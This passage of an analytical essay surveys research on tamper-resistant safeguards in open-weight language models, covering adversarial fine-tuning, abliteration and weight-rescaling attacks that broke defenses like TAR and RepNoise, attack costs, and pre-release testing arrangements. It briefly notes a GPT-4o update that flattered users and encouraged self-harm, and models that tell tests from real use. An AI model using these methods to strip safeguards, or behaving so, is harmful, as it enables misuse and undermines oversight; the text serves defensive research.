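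Testing the developers' own released weights gives better evidence than testing a copy, because the developers can't blame a failure on somebody else's training. Qi and colleagues attacked released checkpoints of RepNoise and TAR, while Che and colleagues and *TamperBench* used released TAR weights. No study in the table clearly tested released weights for any of the other thirteen defenses. Nine of these had tests only on copies, two of which differed a good deal from the original. Zloczower's group changed SAM-unlearning to protect refusals instead of removing knowledge, and the TAR team had to modify MLAC substantially because its developers had designed it for an older kind of language model.

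Results on copies of a defense can be hard to interpret, as the PATCHER comparison shows. PATCHER's developers applied each defense to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model less than a fifth the size of the one TAR was built on, and attacked each resulting model with full fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions in AdvBench that each model answered after fine-tuning on one of three datasets.

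| Safeguard | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

The TAR model did much worse than one with only ordinary safety training. TAR may backfire on a small model, or the copy may have needed different settings. Harm scores after an attack can't distinguish between these explanations, but checking the copy before the attack, as *TamperBench* did, could help.

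Researchers who propose a new defense also have less reason to perfect rival methods than their own. The PATCHER abstract reports 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% reductions in successful attacks compared with the second-best method. All three figures come from attacks with BeaverTails data, and the second-best method in each case was ordinary safety training. With Toxic-DPO data, PATCHER's advantage on AdvBench shrinks to about 6%. PATCHER now needs an outside test, and its developers have released the code.

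Tests that exploit a defense's design are even rarer. Zloczower and colleagues used the same attack on every defense in their 72 runs, changing only its length, so that nobody could attribute the results to a specially designed attack. This makes the failures more striking but survival less informative, because an attacker who had studied the surviving defense might have done better.

### Why researchers attack the same targets

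The availability of weights and code probably explains much of the pattern. TAR's developers released the weights of a defended model, and at least three teams attacked them. O'Brien and colleagues released the *Deep Ignorance* models, so Rosati and colleagues could rescale and fine-tune them without paying for pretraining. Zloczower's group relied on code from the defenses' developers. The public repositories for VAA and CTRAP had no license file, so the group used them only for non-commercial research.

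Releasing weights exposes a defense to criticism that a less open project avoids. A developer who publishes only favorable results and no model may go years without a reported break. Comparing defenses by their number of known failures would then favor those that are hardest to check.

Defenses with clear claims also attract attackers, which is why Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR. Well-known defenses attract them too, and Kuo and colleagues describe TAR and SEAM as two prominent examples of their kind. Once several papers have tested TAR, the next team has a practical reason to test it too, since readers will want to compare the results.

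Compute is a smaller obstacle to attacking a released model than to copying a defense. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* probably cost about $200. That attack used 305 million tokens. The 96 attacks Zloczower and colleagues ran, including those on undefended models, used at most 1.33 billion training tokens in total. At the same price per token, they would have cost less than $900 altogether.

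The rest of the study took much more work. The group built 24 defended models, searched for good settings for several of the defenses, and saved 2,016 versions of the attacked models. Each version answered 1,000 harmful prompts, so the group had to generate and grade about two million answers. The paper doesn't report total computing time, so the exact split is unknown, but the attacks may have been one of the parts that took less of it.

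Reproducing TAR takes a particularly large amount of computation. Its original training ran at least 750 simulated attacks of 64 steps each, or at least 48,000 steps in total, while most outside attacks on it have taken about 1,000 steps. The PATCHER paper argues that the computation becomes prohibitive as the simulated attacks get longer, because TAR runs new ones for every update to the defense. PATCHER reuses each simulated attack for several updates. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because of the computation it required. A team without enough computing power to reproduce TAR can still attack the released checkpoint.

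All of these studies used fairly small models. The same forum post points out that nobody had rigorously studied how the number of steps needed to remove a safeguard changes with model size. Testing the same fifteen defenses on a model with hundreds of billions of weights would cost far more, and few academic groups could do it.

Researchers can get professional credit for attacks. ICLR 2025 accepted both the TAR paper and the paper by Qi and colleagues that broke it, and *TamperBench* appeared at KDD, a large data-mining conference. The rewards for a failed attack are less clear. No study in the table reports a defense's survival as its main result. When VAA held up on Zephyr, Zloczower and colleagues reported it in a paper about how the other defenses had eroded. A team that had attacked only VAA on Zephyr and failed might not have thought the result worth publishing.

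The pool of specialists also seems small. Nicholas Carlini helped write the papers that broke RepNoise and TAR, seven image defenses in 2018 (one of them only partly), thirteen more in 2020, and most of twelve language-model defenses in 2025. He also wrote or co-wrote eight of the 48 works that Zloczower and colleagues cite. Reference lists favor well-known people, so this doesn't measure how many others could do the work. Stephen Casper worked on two of the ten studies in the table, Che and colleagues and *TamperBench*. If a few people choose many of the targets, a defense can go untested because they are busy with something else.

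### What silence is worth

The formula from the first section shows how much an unbroken record should reassure anyone. As an illustration, suppose that a new defense has a 90% chance of being breakable, and that each competent team has a 30% chance of finding the break if one exists. After n independent teams have tried and failed, the chance that the defense is breakable is

0.9 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.1).

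| Failed attempts | Chance that the defense is breakable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.7% |

If nobody publishes failed attempts, a reader can't tell the four rows apart, because all of them show no published break. Suppose there is a 50% chance that five teams have tried and a 50% chance that none has. The chance of seeing no published break is then 100% for an unbreakable defense and about 58% for a breakable one, either because nobody tried (50%) or because all five teams failed (0.5 × 0.7⁵, or about 8%). Seeing no break therefore lowers the chance that the defense is breakable only from 90% to 84%. Evidence that all five teams had tried would lower it to 60%.

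The lack of a reported break is almost no evidence that Antibody, AntiDote, KT-IPA and LoX are excellent defenses. The evidence for VAA on Zephyr is slightly stronger because it survived a recorded attempt to break it. Its harmfulness never rose above 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the defended model had already scored much lower than the undefended one on general ability (42.5% against 66.4%), and the test used only one seed. One failed attempt moves the illustrative figure only from 90% to 86%.

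The 30% is an average, and different teams' chances may depend on the same tools, since researchers in this field share many of them. The original RepNoise tests, Qi's and Zloczower's groups, and the PATCHER comparison all used attack data from BeaverTails. Zloczower's group and *TamperBench* both measured harm with StrongREJECT, a published set of questions and scoring rules. Many teams also train with software from Hugging Face.

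Suppose, again for illustration, that a common toolkit can detect half of all weaknesses. Each team using it has a 60% chance of finding a detectable weakness and no chance of finding any other, so the average chance of finding a weakness is still 30%. After five failures, the chance that the defense is breakable is 82%, not 60%, and after twenty it is still 82%. The first few failures nearly rule out the detectable weaknesses, and further failures add almost no information because every team misses the same remaining ones.

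The same toolkit can still improve each test. The first RepNoise tests used faulty attack code, a mistake that a well-maintained trainer would have avoided. But a sixth team would add more by trying another kind of attack, even a cruder one, than by running the toolkit with a new seed.

### How far automation helps

Automation already handles much of the routine work. With *TamperBench*, a researcher can give one script a model's location and a list of attacks, and the script runs the attacks and scores the results. The main experiment included 40 attempts at each of eight fine-tuning attacks on each of 21 models, for a total of 6,720, which is too many to configure by hand.

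A search like this could have shortened the delay for TAR. Qi and colleagues got several of their results by changing the seed, the trainer or the learning rate schedule, and a program can try many such changes overnight. The search would not have found the weaknesses that Kuo's and Rosati's groups reported in 2026, because someone first had to think of using abliteration or rescaling the weights before fine-tuning, and none of the nine attacks in *TamperBench* does either.

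AI agents might do some of that thinking and also rebuild defenses from their papers. *AutoAdvExBench* tests agents on image defenses, where success is easier to check than for tamper resistance. An agent that rebuilt a tamper-resistance defense would also need to show that its copy worked, because a bug in the copy could be mistaken for a very fast break.

The dated cases are not enough to tell whether automation has shortened the delay. The longest gap with known dates, 14 months, is also the most recent, but it was for filtering, which requires a different kind of attack from RepNoise or TAR, and four defenses are too few to show a trend. Language models may already be saving time on the writing. Zloczower and colleagues used them to help draft their explanatory argument and check their descriptions of other papers. For TAR, at least 57 of the 131 days before the break became public came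 after Qi's group had finished its first evaluation, so faster writing and checking could have shortened the delay even if nobody had found the weakness sooner.

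## Using open scrutiny before weights are released

Qi and colleagues could break RepNoise and TAR because both teams had put defended models online. Testing a safeguard inside the weights requires changing the weights, so opening the test to everyone means releasing the model. That matters little for a small research model, but with a dangerous one, the developer would learn whether the safeguard holds only after deciding to release it.

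Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. At that rate, people would download a model about 13 million times in the 131 days between TAR's publication and its published break. Many of those downloads would be repeats, but an attacker needs only one copy. The next developer could learn from the break, but it would not fix the copies people had already downloaded.

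### What developers do now

Casper and colleagues read the documentation of several image and video models and of ten language-model families, the most downloaded from each of ten leading organizations as of October 2025. Only gpt-oss came with a published report of adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. None of the documents mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have done such work without reporting it.

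OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biological and cyber misuse and compared the result with other open and closed models. This tests how dangerous the model is once its safeguards are gone, but gives little information about how long the safeguards would last.

A second case has appeared since that review. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released an open-weight model called Inkling on 15 July 2026 (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company assumed from the start that people could remove the model's refusals. It trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, tested them on weapons-related and cyber tasks, and gave four outside organizations early access. The altered versions offered no help beyond what existing open-weight models gave, so the company went ahead with the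 release.

Thinking Machines did the fine-tuning itself, however, and described it in a 31 July post that contains no scores. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the release's model card much shorter than he expected from an American lab. Outsiders had no published account of the study to challenge until the weights were public.

The Chinese company Z.ai took a different route in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. It first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners, according to the news article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of the research organization Concordia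 AI says this is the first time he knows of that a Chinese lab has publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds.

Concordia AI and Z.ai then wrote joint guidelines, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The guidelines call for audits with full access to the weights and treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release. They sort models into three zones. A green-zone model is acceptable even after someone has stripped its safeguards, so the developer may publish it. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release, and the developer holds back a red-zone model.

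The framework sets no attack budget, number of outside teams or waiting period, so two developers could both follow it and do very different amounts of testing. It also cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. That assessment is partly Z.ai's judgment of its own conduct, and it doesn't mention whether the security partners tried to remove the safeguards.

There is no common rule elsewhere either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe most risk management as voluntary. They add that testing before release has become harder because models more often tell tests apart from real use.

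### Four ways to organize the attacks

A developer or regulator could arrange for outside attacks before release in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Who attacks | For how long | What counts as failure | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the defense on a small, harmless model | Anyone | No limit | The protected ability returns within the claimed budget | The defense's design and any working attack |
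| Closed challenge | Vetted teams | Weeks or months | A team produces a harmful and still capable model within the budget | Possibly the weights |
| Bounty with counted attempts | Anyone who registers | Until a set number of attempts or hours | The same, with smaller prizes for partial success | Attack methods and some model output |
| Rule requiring a record of attacks | Researchers who have already attacked the method | A minimum period, such as a year | An unrepaired break, or too few serious attempts | Nothing about the new model |

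In the first arrangement, the developer chooses a harmless subject to stand in for the dangerous one, as researchers on data filtering did with medicine. It applies the defense to a small model, publishes the weights and code, and states exactly what the defense should withstand. Whenever an outsider breaks the defense, the developer repeats the attack privately on the large model it plans to release. This avoids the access problem and requires only one small model. But it also makes a working attack public before the large model comes out, which is dangerous if the developer releases that model without fixing the weakness.

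A closed challenge tests the real model. The organizer sets the claim to be tested and the pass mark, vets the teams, gives them access for a set time, and decides whether to release the model only after they report. If the developer picks the teams, it can pick weak ones, so a third party should choose them.

Each additional team raises the chance that someone will find a weakness, but also the chance that someone will leak the weights. Suppose, hypothetically, that each team independently has a 30% chance of finding a weakness if one exists and a 2% chance of leaking the model.

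| Teams | Chance of finding the break | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 5 | 83% | 10% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 33% |

The first ten teams provide most of the benefit, but the risk of a leak keeps growing almost in proportion to the number of teams. Centre for Future Generations' *can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users. That would carry the same risk, because every verified user would be another possible source of a leak.

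The organizer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own computers. Thinking Machines proposes hosted fine-tuning as a stage before release, because the provider can watch what users do and withdraw their access. If the service offered only fine-tuning, teams couldn't try abliteration or the rescaling trick that Rosati and colleagues used on filtered models. To try them, teams would need to run their own code on the weights and inspect the activations without being able to copy either.

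A bounty could use the same computers but admit many more people. Its main advantage would be that the organizer could log every run and publish the number of teams, the hours they worked and the kinds of attack they tried. A record showing that forty teams made 6,000 attempts without success would be far better evidence than an unclaimed prize. To keep people from entering just to get harmful answers, the organizer could show entrants their scores but not the model's answers.

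Paying for well-documented failures would help too, because a team that expects to fail otherwise has little reason to try an unusual attack carefully.

The fourth arrangement requires no access to the new model. Developers could use any defense, but they could count it in a risk assessment only if independent teams had attacked the method and failed to break it. Otherwise, they would have to assess the model as though it had no safeguards, much as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

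Today, this rule would leave developers with almost no defenses to rely on. Even if it required only two outside tests, just five of the fifteen defenses in the survey by Zloczower and colleagues would meet that requirement, and none of the five has a good record. That is useful to know, but a rule this strict could also exclude a good new method that nobody has attacked yet. Publishing defenses on small models would help new methods build a record.

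The record would cover a defense method in general, but the risk comes from the particular model being released. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer changes the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. Under that standard, a developer would still have to test a defense on a different model even if it had a good record on Llama-3. Somebody would also have to keep the records current. For example, Tse and colleagues call data filtering one of the most durable defenses available, partly because of *Deep Ignorance*, but an up-to-date record would also have to list the October 2026 challenge as an unresolved dispute.

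### From a small model to a large one

The first arrangement depends on whether results from small models carry over to larger ones, and successful attacks probably carry over better than failed ones. The attack with a gentler start defeated TAR by exploiting how the defense worked, so a larger model with the same defense could well have the same flaw. The developer can check by running the attack on the larger model. A defense that survives attacks on a small model may still fail on a more capable one.

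Tse and colleagues cite research suggesting that even successful unlearning is not enough in models that learn well from their prompts, because a user can put the missing knowledge back into the prompt. A small model might withstand this attack only because it is bad at using what it reads. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether such models would need more extensive filtering.

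Filtering training data made the 6.9-billion-weight models in *Deep Ignorance* more resistant to tampering, but Casper and colleagues report that the filtering OpenAI tried on the much larger gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that details of the implementation matter. Model size could also explain the difference, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

Testing on a small model can also make a defense look worse than it is. This may have happened when PATCHER's developers tried TAR on a model with 1.5 billion weights. A developer who saw only that result might have rejected a partly useful method.

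Mistakes become more serious as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Applying the defense to models of three or four sizes and running the same attacks on each would show whether resistance rises or falls with size. The developer would still have to extrapolate to the large model, but from a trend instead of a single result.

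### Waiting three, six or twelve months

A regulator might require a defense to be public for a fixed time before anyone relies on it. The known cases show which defenses researchers broke within each of three possible periods, counting from the day each defense appeared.

| Failure | Delay | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, outside its claim | 70 days | Caught | Caught | Caught |
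| TAR, break | 131 days | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| RepNoise, break | 201 days | Missed | Missed by 17 days | Caught |
| SEAM, outside its claim | 5 to 16 months | Missed | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Data filtering, disputed | About 14 months | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A three-month waiting period would have caught neither of the two clear breaks, six months would have caught one, and a year would have caught both. But Qi and colleagues had results on TAR within 74 days, so three months would have been enough for TAR if they had been able to report privately to someone with the power to delay a release. A waiting period therefore works better if researchers can report early than if only published papers count.

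These cases all come from defenses that somebody chose to attack. For the four defenses in the survey with no known outside test, no waiting period that has already passed would have caught anything. Suppose that competent teams attack a defense at an average rate of λ per month, and that each has a chance q of finding a break that exists. The chance that a wait of T months catches it is

1 − e^(−λqT).

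With one attempt a year on average and q = 0.3, a three-month wait has a 7% chance of finding the break, a six-month wait 14%, and a one-year wait 26%. With the same q, five teams recruited for a closed challenge would have an 83% chance, and they might need less than three months. If so, a regulator would do better to require a minimum number of serious attempts rather than a minimum waiting period.

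Z.ai's two-week period was a fifth as long as the shortest delay in the table. It can still be useful, because partners who already have access and a deadline can work faster than academics who choose their own projects. Two weeks may be enough to run known attacks, but the delays in the table suggest that it leaves little time to develop new ones.

Long waits also put developers at a disadvantage. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. Competitors' open models could overtake a new model that was held back for a year, and if one of them was equally dangerous, the wait would have protected nobody. The disadvantage is smaller if the developer tests the defense on small models while the large one is still in training.

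### What a delay is worth

A defense that only delays misuse may be enough if other protections improve in the meantime. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience in their risk thresholds, so a model that is too dangerous to release this year could become acceptable later, for example once companies that make DNA check every order for dangerous sequences. A defense that holds for a year could cover part of the time until then.

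Thinking Machines makes a similar argument for staged access, which gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects, according to eWeek. That is about nine per project, and the volunteers who maintain some of this software might not fix that many in two weeks.

How long a defense delays an attacker depends on how much it costs to undo. The 2026 forum estimate of about $200 to undo *Deep Ignorance*, on a model with about seven billion weights, is very rough. It covers the computing for the longest attack in the original study and leaves out skilled work, failed runs and the search for training data. O'Brien and colleagues reported that filtering resisted that attack, so undoing the defense completely could cost more, although the rescaling trick could lower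 the cost.

The cost for larger models is even less certain. The forum post assumes, for illustration, that it follows

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)ᵏ,

where C₀ is the cost for a model with N₀ weights and C the cost for one with N. If C₀ is $200 at seven billion weights, then for a model the size of GLM-5.3, with 320 billion, the cost is about $1,400 if k = 0.5, $9,100 if k = 1 and $420,000 if k = 2. Nobody has published a measurement of k. Each training step costs more on a larger model, which raises k, but a larger model may need fewer steps, which lowers it. Even N can be ambiguous, since Inkling has 975 billion weights but uses only 41 billion of them at a time.

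Suppose that computing costs fall by a factor of g each year and the attacker has a budget of B. The defense stays out of reach for

t = ln(C/B) / ln g

years. With a budget of $10,000 and a defense that costs $50,000 to undo, t is 4.8 years if g = 1.4, the forum post's figure for better hardware alone. It drops to 1.1 years if g = 4.2, which also counts better algorithms. The second rate may be too pessimistic, because it describes cheaper ways to train new models and may not apply to fine-tuning a fixed set of weights. At $200, the attacker could afford the attack fifty times over on the first day, so computing cost alone would buy no time at all.

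The budget that matters belongs to the first capable group that shares a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, rather than to the typical attacker, because everyone else can then use that copy. A defense that stops 99 attackers out of 100 may therefore cause very little delay if the hundredth publishes, though hosting platforms can slow the spread somewhat by removing such copies.

### What gates and published breaks cost

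Most of the evidence about tamper resistance exists because researchers could download models without permission. Thinking Machines likewise argues that researchers know refusals are shallow only because they could study open weights directly. If every model had to pass a pre-release gate, small academic groups would have trouble paying for the tests, and fewer people could find the next weakness. A gate that covered small research models would also block the first arrangement, which depends on publishing them freely.

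Which models the gate covers therefore matters a great deal. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open models that approach or match the frontier in risky areas, and recommend the most intensive testing for those that exceed the best closed models. They suggest simpler checks for models well below the frontier. This protects most research, but it relies on correctly measuring what a model can do before release, including what someone could get from it by fine-tuning.

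Comparing a new model with those already available, as Thinking Machines did, also reduces the burden. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If each new model were 5% more dangerous than the last, the tenth would be 63% more dangerous than the starting point. A fixed upper limit would prevent this buildup, but someone would have to choose the limit.

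A pre-release test can require more work than its results justify, even when it targets the right risk. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that researchers document each evaluation's effectiveness and its burden on the developer, so that regulators can choose the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. For tamper resistance, nobody yet knows which attacks are redundant. Che and colleagues found overlap among their eleven attacks, which suggests that a much shorter list might work nearly as well if it included different kinds of attack.

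Publishing a break can show attackers what works, so software researchers usually tell the manufacturer first and publish after it has had time to send out a fix. For an open-weight model, this works only before release, while the developer can still change the defense or hold the model back. After release, downloaded copies stay vulnerable no matter how long the researcher waits to publish.

Keeping an attack secret would still protect some people if the attack were new and the model dangerous. For most of the breaks so far, secrecy would have achieved little, because the models were small, the methods were mostly ordinary fine-tuning, and versions of other models with their safeguards removed were already common. It would also have left developers believing that TAR withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps, and one of them might have relied on that to release a dangerous model.

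Researchers can also publish an attack's results without the exact settings needed to repeat it. A public report could name the claim tested, the assumption the attack changed, and the harm and ability measured afterward. Only the defense's developers and a few reviewers who repeat the attack would receive the settings. Other researchers would be less able to check the work, which seems acceptable if the model is dangerous. The restriction seems unnecessary for a harmless stand-in, where full publication gives more people a chance to find mistakes.

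Researchers need legal protection for either kind of report, because without it someone who finds a break before release may decide it is safest to tell nobody. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer a safe harbor, meaning a promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research, and that some even put legal or technical obstacles in the way of such research. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets out conditions under which the company will treat outside security research as authorized.
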